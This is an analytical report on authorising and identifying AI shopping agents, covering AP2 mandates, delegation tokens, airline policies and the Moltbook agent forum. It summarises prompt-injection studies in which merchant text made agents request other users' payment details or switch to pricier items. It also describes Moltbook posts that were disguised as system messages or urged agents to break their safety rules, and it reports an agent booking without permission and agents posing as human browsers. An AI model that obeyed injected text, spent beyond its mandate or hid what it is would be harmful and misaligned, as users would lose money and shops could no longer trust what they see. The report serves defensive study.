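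A shop has practical reasons to want agents to identify themselves. A thief who has taken over an account can use software that behaves much like a customer's agent, and agents can make far more requests than people do. Amazon also has commercial reasons. According to The Indian Express, Perplexity said Amazon sued because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising". Amazon's complaint about Muse partly supports this claim, because Amazon objected that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages.

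Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works like a human one, and that a person who sends an assistant shopping does not normally need the shop's consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported the company in court along with Mozilla and others. EFF argues that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers whose tools could help users. The comparison with a human assistant is a persuasive argument for the customer's freedom to choose help, but it does not address the load that software can create.

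A label could meet many of the shop's practical concerns without a ban. The shop could limit how quickly a declared agent makes requests, or ask the customer to confirm a purchase. But the agent's maker can't control how the shop uses the label, and the shop may refuse the agent or show it worse offers because of it.

To see how this rewards hiding, suppose an agent's users want to buy from 100 shops, and 30 of those refuse any agent that identifies itself. An honest agent works at 70 shops. If it poses as an ordinary browser and half of the 30 fail to notice, it works at 85. Even if all 30 catch it, it still works at 70, the same number as before. Hiding costs something only if some of the friendly shops turn it away as a suspicious bot, or if somebody penalises the deception. Leaving penalties aside, an agent reaches more shops by hiding when

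*b* × *m* > *f*,

where *b* is the number of shops that refuse declared agents, *m* is the share of them that miss a hidden one, and *f* is the number of friendly shops that would turn a hidden agent away. In the example, hiding gains 15 shops, so it pays unless at least 15 friendly shops reject the disguised agent.

As more legitimate agents hide that they are agents, a shop can infer less from a missing agent label. An automated visitor that identifies itself as Chrome could be working for a thief or a customer, and a shop that blocks both loses sales.

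### Agents that look like people

The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) found that most of the 30 agents it covered had no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI. Six explicitly used Chrome-like User-Agent strings and home or local network addresses. Sixteen had no clear public statement about how they treat robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or web access in general. The makers of Browser Use advertised that their agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". Companies that sell agent-building tools to businesses generally left disclosure to their customers.

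These counts are consistent with the incentive to hide, but they do not show that the incentive caused the silence. Some agents may send Chrome's name because pages break without it, and some companies may not have documented what they do. Perplexity's refusal to use an identifying line is more direct evidence, because Amazon had already said it would not authorize the company's agents. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests about three weeks after Amazon blocked the agent, and gave no reason.

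Agents that hide what they are can still be detected. Amazon blocked Muse even though, by Amazon's own account, the agent did not identify itself. Help Net Security reports that Cequence detected another undeclared agent on a large telecom company's website. The agent's traffic appeared the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, and grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The agent signed in, passed the second login check, read bills and put phones in shopping carts while presenting itself as a desktop browser.

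A routine browser update exposed the suspicious traffic. The telecom company's human customers took about two weeks to switch to the new version, while the share of suspicious traffic using it rose from almost none to around 98% in about 48 hours. This suggested that a single operator was updating a large group of browsers on its own servers. Comparing update speeds would work less well for detecting Comet, which runs on customers' own computers.

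Cequence's system rated more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the telecom company let the traffic continue under monitoring. The company admitted the agent without a label, but a label would have saved it from having to investigate the traffic. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. Cequence recommends reserving extra checks for riskier steps such as payments, which would give honest agents less reason to conceal what they are on other pages.

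### United and Delta choose differently

In November 2026, two US airlines had opposite policies on AI agents. On 11 November, United Airlines announced in *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) that it would restrict unauthorized personal agents on its website and app and through travel agencies. United cited exposed login details, unintended purchases and misuse of frequent-flyer miles. It gave no figures, but the risk of unwanted bookings is real. Meta employees who tested Muse reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission. Meta called the problems they found "isolated incidents".

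United also pointed out that a person must confirm at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances such as explosives. Disclosure matters here even if the agent does exactly what the traveller wants, because if an undisclosed agent ticks the box, the airline has a record of a human confirmation that never took place.

United also has commercial motives, according to Henry Harteveldt, an aviation analyst quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. He thinks the airline wants to avoid both another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers and the cost of a surge in automated flight searches.

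Delta lets agents book through customers' authenticated accounts and holds the customers responsible for overseeing and authorizing the transactions, as Biometric Update's *Indicio* reports. Under this policy, an agent has much less reason to hide from the airline that it is one. Even if the agent identified itself, evidence of consent would still be needed to prove that the traveller had approved a particular ticket.

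Colhoun, in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*, relays trade press reports that United's contract with passengers now lets it cancel without notice any booking managed by an agent. If United catches an agent, the traveller could lose a seat because of how the agent's maker chose to present it. United can authorize agents, but Colhoun reports that it has no agreements in place, so for now even an agent that identifies itself can't book a flight with United.

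## How a shop can check an agent's authority to buy

An airline that accepts orders from agents needs a way to tell whether the customer approved them. Suppose a traveller asks a booking agent to buy her a ticket to Denver for at most $400 before Friday. The booking agent hands the fare search to another company's agent, then orders a $372 seat from the airline. If the booking agent signs its web requests, the airline can tell whose agent sent them. But it still doesn't know whether the traveller wanted the ticket, what limit she set, or whether she has since changed her mind.

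### Why lending a password fails

The traveller could give the agent her airline password or card number, as people already do. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), the NCCoE listed people oversharing credentials with agents among the problems it was seeing in August.

An agent with a user's password can do everything her account allows, so an agent that needs to buy one ticket could also spend her miles or cancel next month's trip. The $400 limit appears only in the agent's instructions, which the airline never sees. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who puts her card details and a budget in an agent's prompt. The budget then holds only if the model works reliably and no attacker manipulates the model.

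The airline's records also become less useful, since a login with the traveller's password looks the same whoever entered it. South (2025) calls this impersonation in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation. He recommends delegation, in which the agent proves that it has limited authority and others can tell it apart from the user.

If the search agent has to log in to see members' fares, the booking agent must give it the traveller's password, and the search agent can then buy tickets too. The traveller can stop it only by changing the password, which also cuts off the booking agent. An API key has the same faults unless the airline issues each agent a separate key with narrow permissions.

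### Three tokens in place of a password

South and colleagues build their proposal on two standards that many websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user allow one service to use her account at another, for example so that a calendar can read her flights from an airline. OpenID Connect adds a login provider that confirms who she is. For the Denver trip, the proposal would work like this:

1. The traveller logs in, and the provider issues a user ID token, which is a signed statement about her.
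2. She registers the booking agent with the provider. An agent ID token gives the agent a unique identifier and can describe its abilities and limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to both of the others and sets the limits.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline, which verifies them through the provider.

In simplified form, the delegation token might look like this:

```
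user:    hash of the traveller's ID token
agent:   hash of the booking agent's ID token
may:     buy one airline ticket, at most $400
expires: Thursday, midnight
revoked? ask provider.example
signed:  the traveller's key
```

The two hashes tie the permission to one person and one agent. A thief who presents this delegation token with another agent's ID token will fail the check. The airline should also require the agent to sign the order with its own key, because otherwise a thief could copy all three tokens and present them together.

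The airline then compares the order with the limits. One ticket for $372 on Wednesday passes, but a ticket for $410 fails no matter what the agent has read or concluded in the meantime.

To turn the traveller's wishes into limits that ordinary software can check, South and colleagues suggest that a language model draft rules from her instructions and that she review them before they take effect. They trust rules about resources, such as which websites or accounts an agent may use, more than rules about tasks. Software can easily enforce "at most $400", but "not too early in the morning" may remain an instruction that the agent can misread. They leave open how reliably a model would translate such instructions.

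### Authority should shrink at each hand-over

The search agent needs to look up fares, and it has no reason to spend money. The booking agent can therefore sign a second, smaller grant that contains a hash of the first:

| Grant | Permission | Spending limit | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to booking agent | Search for and buy one ticket | $400 | Thursday, midnight |
| Booking agent to search agent | Search for fares | $0 | Tuesday, 6 p.m. |

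Anyone who checks the chain starts with the traveller's signature and works down. An action is valid only if every grant permits it, the earliest expiry applies, and the lowest spending limit wins. Suppose the search agent dishonestly writes its own helper a grant for $1,000. The helper's limit is then

min(400, 0, 1,000) = 0,

so the false grant gains it nothing.

This rule doesn't prevent double spending. If the booking agent authorizes two helpers to spend up to $400 each, both chains are valid, and the helpers can buy two $390 tickets for $780 in total. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the traveller's bank is the obvious candidate because both payments pass through it.

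In the Denver example, the airline needs to check only the traveller's grant to the booking agent, because the booking agent places the order. If the search agent placed it, the airline would need to check the whole chain of grants. South warns that such chains still lack clear mechanisms for reducing authority at each step. He finds that existing OAuth standards work well inside one organisation but may be inadequate when agents work across organisations or keep working after the user has left.

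The airline can read a token's expiry date in the token itself, but it has to ask the provider whether the token has been revoked. If it asks at 1:30 p.m. and keeps the answer for an hour, the agent's order at 2:10 will pass even if the traveller revoked the token at 2:00. Asking about every order would prevent this, but the provider would then learn about every order, and sales would stop whenever its server failed. Revoking the booking agent's grant also ends the search agent's, provided that whoever checks the chain checks the first link again.

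### The same purchase under AP2

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. AP2 uses signed permissions called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card, and goes to the companies that handle the money. Both begin as open mandates, which contain limits, and the agent later adds closed mandates for a particular order.

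Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the traveller's purchase would go roughly as follows:

1. The booking agent drafts the two open mandates, which include the agent's public key.
2. A screen that no AI controls, such as one in the traveller's wallet app, shows her the limits. She approves with a fingerprint, and the app signs.
3. She puts her phone away. The search agent reports fares, and the booking agent chooses the $372 seat.
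4. The airline signs an order containing the flight and the price.
5. The booking agent signs two closed mandates, each with a hash of the airline's order.
6. The wallet provider checks the Payment Mandates and releases a payment token for this order.
7. The airline checks the Checkout Mandates, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order.
8. The airline and the processor send signed receipts.

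| Party | Signs | Holds | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, through her wallet app | Open mandates | Her signing key | The limits on the screen |
| Booking agent | Closed mandates | Open mandates, its own key, receipts | Which limits cover the order |
| Search agent | Nothing | A list of fares | Nothing |
| Airline | The order and its receipt | Checkout Mandates | Order, seller and item |
| Wallet provider | Nothing before payment | Card details | Amount, payee, card and date |
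| Payment processor | Payment receipt | Payment token | Link between token and order |

The shared hash stops anyone from moving an approval to another order. If the agent raised the price to $395 after step 4, the order would have a different hash and the mandates would no longer match it.

The airline also has to decide whom to trust to confirm that the traveller approved the purchase. Her bank or another outside issuer can vouch for the app that asked her. Alternatively, the company that supplies the agent can sign with its own key, and the airline trusts that company to have obtained her consent. The second option is simpler to set up but provides weaker evidence in a dispute, because the company confirming her consent is the one whose agent made the purchase.

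AP2's limits are awkward for buying flights. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two limits for the Checkout Mandate, a list of allowed sellers and a list of acceptable items by identifier. The traveller would have to approve particular flights in advance or leave the item limit out. A condition such as "nonstop, landing before noon" would require a new kind of limit, and a shop that didn't recognise it would have to treat it as failed. The shop could then ask the traveller to come back and approve the order herself. The price limit is also ambiguous, since the documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 in an example. If a developer entered 400 to mean $400, a wallet that followed the definition would treat it as four dollars.

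AP2 covers this purchase only because the search agent can't buy anything. The current version doesn't cover the transfer of a mandate from one shopping agent to another. AP2 requires the agent to wait for a rejection before it uses the same open mandate for a second order, and it calls for ordinary software rather than the AI model to guard the signing key. Rejecting a second, overlapping order is the best protection against buying two $390 tickets, but it is optional for wallet providers and processors, the parties an attacker is least likely to control.

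The designers recommend giving each mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. The open mandates in the documentation's examples last one hour, which is long enough to buy shoes but too short for an agent that waits days for a fare to drop. The documentation also recommends that the agent's software let users manage active mandates. A user who suspects that the agent has been hijacked would want to manage them somewhere else, such as in a wallet app, but the designers left this outside the specification too.

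### What the card networks and FIDO add

Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* describes it as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions that a user authorized. It is mainly useful after a purchase, when, for example, a traveller, an airline and a bank disagree about what the agent was supposed to do.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies earlier. The agent signs its web requests, and the shop checks that the signing key belongs to an agent Visa has approved. This helps the airline tell a shopping agent from a scraper, but it doesn't show that the traveller agreed to pay $372.

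| Scheme | What it proves | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation token (South and colleagues) | This agent acts for this user within these limits | Services that trust the login provider | Research proposal, 2025 |
| AP2 Checkout Mandate | The user approved this order, or limits that cover it | The shop | Version 0.2, a pre-release |
| AP2 Payment Mandate | The user approved this payment, or limits that cover it | Wallet provider, card network, processor | Version 0.2, a pre-release |
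| Verifiable Intent | What the user authorized the agent to do | The parties to a transaction or dispute | Under development at FIDO |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent sent this request | The shop | Announced October 2025 |

In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, took on AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common standards. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair a group working on payments. A second group works on how users authorize agents and how services tell an agent's actions from a person's. Its chairs are from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and one of its vice-chairs is from Amazon. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes the specifications as still in development.

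Real-world experience is scarce. In August 2026, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, in *Beyond the Mandate*, could find no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. Two months later, a company called Proof claimed to be the first with identity checks and signed transaction approvals for agents in production, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity* (2026). The claim concerns a separate protocol called x401.

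### A valid order for the wrong seller

Now suppose the traveller doesn't restrict the agent to particular sellers, because she wants the cheapest fare. On Wednesday the search agent finds a site that claims the airline has withdrawn its remaining seats under $400 and that the site holds the last one, at $390. The claim is false and the seat doesn't exist. The booking agent accepts it and places the order. Every check then passes:

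- The traveller's signature on the open mandates is valid.
- The booking agent signed the closed mandates with the key that the traveller approved.
- $390 is less than $400.
- Wednesday is before Friday.
- The seller signed the order, and the hashes match.

In what computer scientists call the confused deputy problem, a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, after a case in which a compiler had permission to write to a protected directory. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

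Limiting the search agent's authority did not help the traveller. The search agent could not spend any money, but the booking agent used its report to decide how to spend $390. The shop's checks don't help either, because the shop is the attacker. Those checks protect an honest airline from a bad agent. A traveller dealing with a bad shop depends on her wallet provider and her bank.

AP2's documentation assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker, so the limits are there to cap the loss. With this mandate the traveller can lose at most $400, as long as someone blocks a second purchase. That is far better than losing control of her whole account, but the cap applies to each traveller separately, so a seller who persuades 1,000 agents can still collect $390,000.

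In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) attacked a shopping agent that used the first version of AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Text hidden in product information changed the product ranking every time, and a malicious user's instructions exposed data from another account in 20% of cases. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) points out that the experiment used only ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, and had no harmless comparison case.

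Louck and colleagues ran a much larger test and released a suite of 1,544 scenarios. They assumed an honest user and a dishonest merchant who controls only the text in its listings. On the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default, the text led the agent to request another user's payment details in 90% of attempts. In 56%, it led the agent to assemble a cart that differed from what the user had been shown.

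Their third attack resembles the false claim about the airline's seats. The merchant added one factual statement, about stock or how products were related, and the agent switched from a cheaper item to a more expensive one in 73.3% of attempts. The statement contained no command for the model to refuse, and the cart matched the listing exactly. The attack worked to some degree on all 17 Google models tested and on Google's consumer assistant. But it succeeded only 1.2% of the time on one of two models from other companies, so better training can apparently help. A traveller has no good way to find out which kind of model her agent uses.

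These rates don't measure how often agents lose money in real shops, since the merchants were hostile by design. The rates also depend on the sample agent. Louck and colleagues found that the AP2 sample for purchases with the user present left the limits empty, so no purchase could break them. The sample for purchases in the user's absence set a price range and a list of payees, which would have stopped the fake ticket seller unless it was on the list.

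Aviv and colleagues examined version 0.2 more broadly. They catalogued 48 threats, rated eight of them high in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their own test system. They assumed the cryptography worked, so their attacks went through the surrounding parts, such as an agent's tools and messages. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) covers AP2 and three other protocols and likewise concludes that checking each message on its own is not enough. The authorization, the payment and the service the buyer receives have to stay consistent across all parties and stages.

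The signatures could even weaken the traveller's protection afterwards, if banks came to treat a valid mandate as proof that the customer had agreed to the purchase. Mandates in AP2 are meant to serve as evidence in disputes, and hers shows that she approved any purchase up to $400 from any seller. It can't show that a false statement led the agent to make this purchase. The specification leaves the rules for resolving disputes to others. According to Biometric Update, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson said at an industry conference in 2026 that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. She welcomed the new protocols but thought that regulation would be needed as well.

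### Narrower limits and more questions

The traveller can tighten her instructions, but each way of doing so removes some of the reason for using an agent:

| Limit or step | Effect on the $390 order | Cost to the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Only three named airlines | Blocks it | She misses a $310 fare from a fourth airline |
| Maximum of $350 | Blocks it, but not a fake ticket at $349 | She misses real fares between $350 and $400 |
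| Only two named flights | Blocks it | She has to do most of the search herself |
| Expiry after one hour | Blocks it if the false offer appears later | The agent can't wait for a lower fare |
| Her approval before payment | Blocks it if she notices the seller | She must be reachable before the fare changes |

A list of sellers looks like the best option for flights, because few airlines serve any one route and the traveller can probably name them. It works less well for a used book or a spare part, where the best offer may come from a shop she has never heard of. Her bank could help there by keeping its own list of known merchants and asking her only about new ones. Under AP2, a wallet provider can also send an order back for her approval if it can't confirm that the order meets the limits.

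Approval works only if the user reads what she approves. South and colleagues call the danger prompt fatigue, and in a separate work South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply. Both works rely on argument rather than measurement. NIST official Ryan Galluzzo warned about "consent exhaustion" at a 2026 conference.

A rough calculation shows why the number of prompts matters. Asking about an order is worthwhile when

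*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the share of orders that are bad, *d* is the share of bad orders that the traveller would catch, *L* is the loss from each, and *c* is the cost of asking, in her time and in fares that disappear while she decides. Suppose the loss is $390, each question costs her the equivalent of $1, and she catches half of the bad orders. Asking pays if more than one order in 195 is bad. If constant prompts have made her careless and she catches only one in ten, it pays only when more than one order in 39 is bad. A system that asks about everything can therefore protect her less than one that asks only about unfamiliar sellers.

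Louck and colleagues designed a defence along these lines. It ties each request for payment details to the user's own session and compares each item in the cart with the listing the agent saw. In their tests, this blocked the first two attacks without stopping any legitimate order. The third attack leaves no inconsistency to detect, so the defence asks the user to confirm spending that she has not authorized. Most of these confirmations are unnecessary if she has stated a budget. But the traveller had stated one, and $390 is within it, so the defence would presumably let the fake ticket through too.

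### Linking one person's errands

Strong proof of authority can also be used to track the user. The traveller's delegation token contains a hash of her user ID token. If her agent presents the same hash everywhere, it becomes a persistent identifier of the kind Flanagan warned about, and sites can use it to match their records. The login provider may learn even more than the sites, since it can record every service that checks a token. South and colleagues accept that central logging and matching across websites are weaknesses of the OpenID approach.

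One option is to show the shop less of the mandate. AP2's mandates use a format in which the app that signs can replace individual entries with hashes. Suppose the traveller allows three airlines. The signed mandate contains three hashes, and the agent reveals only the entry for the airline it is buying from. That airline hashes the entry and finds a match, which confirms that it is on the list, but it can't read the other two entries. Each entry includes random text, because otherwise the airline could hash its competitors' names and look for matches. The app can also add dummy hashes to hide how many airlines she allowed.

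AP2 also limits what each company sees. The airline receives the mandate about the flight, but the $400 maximum is in the Payment Mandate. If the airline knew she would pay $400, it would have less reason to offer her $372 next time. This limit is weaker when an airline processes its own payments, which AP2 allows.

Selective disclosure doesn't fully protect privacy. The agent decides which entries to reveal, so an attacker who hijacks it may be able to get the hidden ones too. The open mandate also includes the agent's public key, and an agent that used the same key for every errand would be as easy to track as one that gave a name. Using a new key for each errand would avoid this.

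A stronger reply is to prove authority without revealing a name. Zero-knowledge proofs show mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In principle, an agent could prove that some recognised bank had approved spending at least $372 without showing which customer, or even which bank, was involved. Aviv and colleagues cite Acharya, who combines such proofs with digital credentials and concludes that agents could make trusted payments without a central intermediary. In Europe, a consortium called WE BUILD has proposed a trusted identity layer for agents. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* connects that work to the EU's digital identity wallets, which could supply the credentials. Adoption is harder. South and colleagues note that OpenID already has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens,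 which credential-based systems would have to reproduce at scale.

The traveller can't stay anonymous for the whole purchase, because the airline needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket. Anonymity makes more sense during the search, when the agent may visit 20 sites and buy from one. The other 19 don't need the traveller's identity. If a site needs to stop a visitor from overloading its servers, the login provider can give it an identifier for the traveller that no other site receives.

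## Moltbook, a social network of agents without verified identity

Moltbook is a forum that opened in late January 2026 for AI agents to post, comment and vote while people watched. It had no way of determining how many people were behind its accounts. Within days it claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Screenshots in which agents seemed to discuss their own consciousness or plot against their owners spread worldwide, and almost nobody could say who had written the posts.

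Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent working on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent joined by sending Moltbook a single request, with no login. A person then claimed the agent by confirming an email address and posting on X. After that, the agent regularly fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server and followed it.

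Claiming an agent tied it to an X account, but did not show whether a real person used that account, whether the same person had claimed other agents, or whether an AI wrote the posts.

### Three separate failures

On 31 January, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook's site sends to every browser. Such a key is normally harmless because the database limits what each visitor can see, but Moltbook had not set those limits. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could read the API keys of about 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys for OpenAI's services. Anyone could also rewrite posts. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of Wiz's first message and later reset every agent's key.

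**Stolen identity.** With an agent's API key, a stranger could post as that agent. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that the most alarming post, in which an agent seemed to propose a secret channel that humans could not read, came from a person who had used the hole in the database to post under an agent's credentials. If each agent had signed its posts with a private key kept on its owner's machine, the database would have held only public keys, and a rewritten post would have failed the signature check.

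**Many accounts per person.** The database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88, and nothing limited how fast anyone could register more. The average is a poor guide to how many agents a typical owner had. Some agents may have had no owner, because agents registered before anyone claimed them. Signatures would not stop one person from running many accounts, because a program can easily generate a million key pairs.

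**People posing as agents.** Wiz showed that a person could publish an "agent" post with an ordinary web request. In February, Moltbook began to set puzzles that an agent had to solve before its post appeared. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) found that a person could solve them by hand or with a language model. Any test that an AI can pass has this weakness, because a person can use the AI to pass it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% when Moltbook extended the puzzles on 25 February. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzles may not have caused the rise.

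### Why an open forum can't count people

In his 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, John Douceur of Microsoft Research named the attack after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. He asked whether the members of an open network could rule out the attack without a central authority to vouch for anyone.

A member knows a stranger only through messages, and one computer can send messages under two identities. A member could demand proof of resources, for example by making every newcomer solve a hard puzzle at the same moment. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest newcomer the network admits can still pass as ρ newcomers, rounded down. If the puzzles come at different times, the attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number of newcomers. Asking existing members to vouch for new ones also fails once enough of the existing members are fake.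 Douceur concluded that without a central authority the attack is always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

A network can still make the attack expensive. On Moltbook, a script that registered ten accounts a second would have needed just under 42 hours to create 1.5 million, at almost no cost. A price per account changes the sums as follows:

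| Cost per account | 1.5 million accounts | 17,001 accounts, enough to outvote 17,000 owners with one vote each | 50 accounts, enough to promote one post |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $15,000 | $170 | $0.50 |
| $1 | $1,500,000 | $17,001 | $50 |
| $20 | $30,000,000 | $340,020 | $1,000 |

A charge of $1 would have stopped most people from inflating the membership for fun. It would hardly have hindered anyone who wanted to push a single post, because the average Moltbook post received 2.4 upvotes and 50 would have made it stand out. In general, an attack with *n* accounts at a cost of *c* each pays when

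*n* × *c* < *u* × *V*,

where *V* is what the attacker gains from each use of the accounts and *u* is the number of uses before the forum bans them. Quick bans therefore work like a higher price. Honest members pay the price as well, and $20 is a bigger obstacle to a hobbyist than to a thief who hopes to empty a cryptocurrency wallet.

The effect of per-account limits also depends on the price of an account. On 8 February, Moltbook capped new agents at three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average first-day activity fell by 88%. But an operator who wants 3,000 posts on the first day can register 1,000 agents, at no extra cost if accounts are free.

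Moltbook did have a barrier of sorts, because claiming an agent required an X account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents by 9 March, almost all of them to exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. These links don't rule out bot farms, because an operator could have opened a new X account for each agent. The profiles are consistent with that, since the typical X account had no followers and 71.1% had neither a picture nor a description.

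### Inferring control from the timing of posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which agents had posted without human prompting. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, and Moltbook's instructions at first told agents to check the forum every four hours or more. An agent acting alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt one at any time.

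Li measured how evenly an account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give 0.16. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 and 4 hours have the same mean but give 1.29. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1 as influenced by humans.

The method needs at least five posts to classify an account, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts that posted over the two weeks had that many. It classified 15.3% of those as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as in between. The accounts classified as human-influenced are therefore less than a tenth of all the accounts that posted.

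Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. None came from an account whose posting was clearly regular. Three themes, including the talk of consciousness and a mock religion about crustaceans, began with accounts that posted irregularly. Li also attributes a fourth theme, manifestos against humanity, to people, because the manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after Moltbook went offline and reset its keys. The account that posted the first manifesto was in the middle range of regularity. Moltbook's instructions had suggested the fifth theme, and the origin of the sixth, secret languages, remained unresolved.

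Nobody can put a margin of error on these results, because there is no set of posts whose real authors are known. Li mainly checked the results against the outage. In the first six hours after it, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as a sign that people had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li also reports a surge of regular accounts in the days after the restart, and attributes it to scheduled agents returning before people did. Li reports that the outage lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times listed in the paper are about 68 hours apart.

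The outage also distorts the measure. As Li describes the calculation, it leaves out only gaps shorter than one second. An agent that posted every four hours except during the outage, with ten four-hour gaps and one of 44 hours, would score 1.5 and count as human-influenced. On 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, Moltbook also changed the checking interval to 30 minutes, so an agent that followed the schedule perfectly could look erratic.

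Later data raise a more basic doubt, because they show that a script can be as irregular as a person. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 busiest accounts that were still active at the end of their 40-day study. Of these, 99 had irregular timing, but the researchers judged them to be automated because many acted in bursts with less than a second between actions. The study counted comments as well as posts, so its figures are not directly comparable with Li's.

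Timing is much better evidence that several accounts are linked. Li found that four accounts had written 32.4% of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The obvious explanation is that one operator was running a script, although the comments were more varied than Li expected from a single source.

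Li's broader claim that people were behind the posts that made headlines remains plausible, and the forged post about a secret channel supports it. But the 54.8% figure is not a usable estimate of how much of Moltbook was human.

### Did the agents manipulate one another?

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over the nine days to 5 February. Its software searched posts and comments for telltale patterns and flagged 15,915 attacks. It classed 61.5% as what the paper calls API injection, 31.9% as social engineering (talking a target into something, such as urging agents to "break free" of their safety rules), and 3.7% as prompt injection.

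Zhang and colleagues conclude that social engineering far outperforms prompt injection, but their percentages count attempts, so they don't show which attacks worked. The counts are also doubtful. The 3.7% share for prompt injection is about 590 cases, yet 10a Labs found 1,884 posts carrying a prompt injection from a single campaign on 31 January. The injection was disguised as a system message with commands to upvote and follow. Zhang and colleagues' archive may have missed those posts, or their software may have misclassified them.

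Attack posts in Zhang and colleagues' data had an average score of 309.3, six times the average of 51.3 for ordinary posts. Four posts with scores between 585,886 and 730,718 account for much of the difference. Even if all 15,915 attacks had been posts, these four would have supplied 56% of the total score, and the average without them would have been at most 136. Three of the four came from accounts that Li links to the 12-second operation. In 40 days of data, Zerhoudi and colleagues found no post with more than 7,858 upvotes, so the huge scores may have come from rigged voting that Moltbook later corrected. Another post in the same data as the attacks contained working code for casting 50 votes at once. The scores are therefore poor evidence that agents found the attacks appealing.

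The replies are better evidence of whether the attacks had an effect. About 17% of the responses to attacks discussed the ideas in them, 7.5% warned against them or reported them, and 4.9% agreed with them, though an agent that writes "I agree" has not necessarily done what the attack asked.

Later studies give a less dramatic picture. 10a Labs classed 18.28% of 228,684 posts as harmful, but most of these contained only manipulative rhetoric, a category the company says its method may overcount. It found explicit malice in 1.48%, including attempts to steal API keys and to get agents to install malicious skills (add-ons that give an agent new abilities). The study measured what agents were exposed to and did not test whether any were deceived by it. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) found political propaganda in 1% of 673,127 posts.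 Ten accounts wrote 24% of it, and 69% of the comments on it were neither political nor propaganda.

The evidence that a few people could flood the forum is far stronger than the evidence that they persuaded its agents. 10a Labs recorded 4,999 posts in a minute, probably from one operator. Fake accounts on that scale also make karma, Moltbook's reputation score, easy to inflate.

### Proving that one person is behind an account

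Moltbook could have limited each person's accounts if it had been able to count people. In *Personhood Credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues propose a way to do this without learning anyone's name. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and websites cannot use it to follow her from one site to another. It could work like this:

1. The issuer checks that a woman is a real person who has not enrolled before, for example by examining a passport.
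2. Her phone creates a secret number. The issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list without seeing the number itself.
3. When she joins a forum, her phone hashes the secret together with the forum's name. It sends the result with a zero-knowledge proof that the secret belongs to somebody on the list.
4. The forum checks the proof and turns her away if it has seen the same result before.

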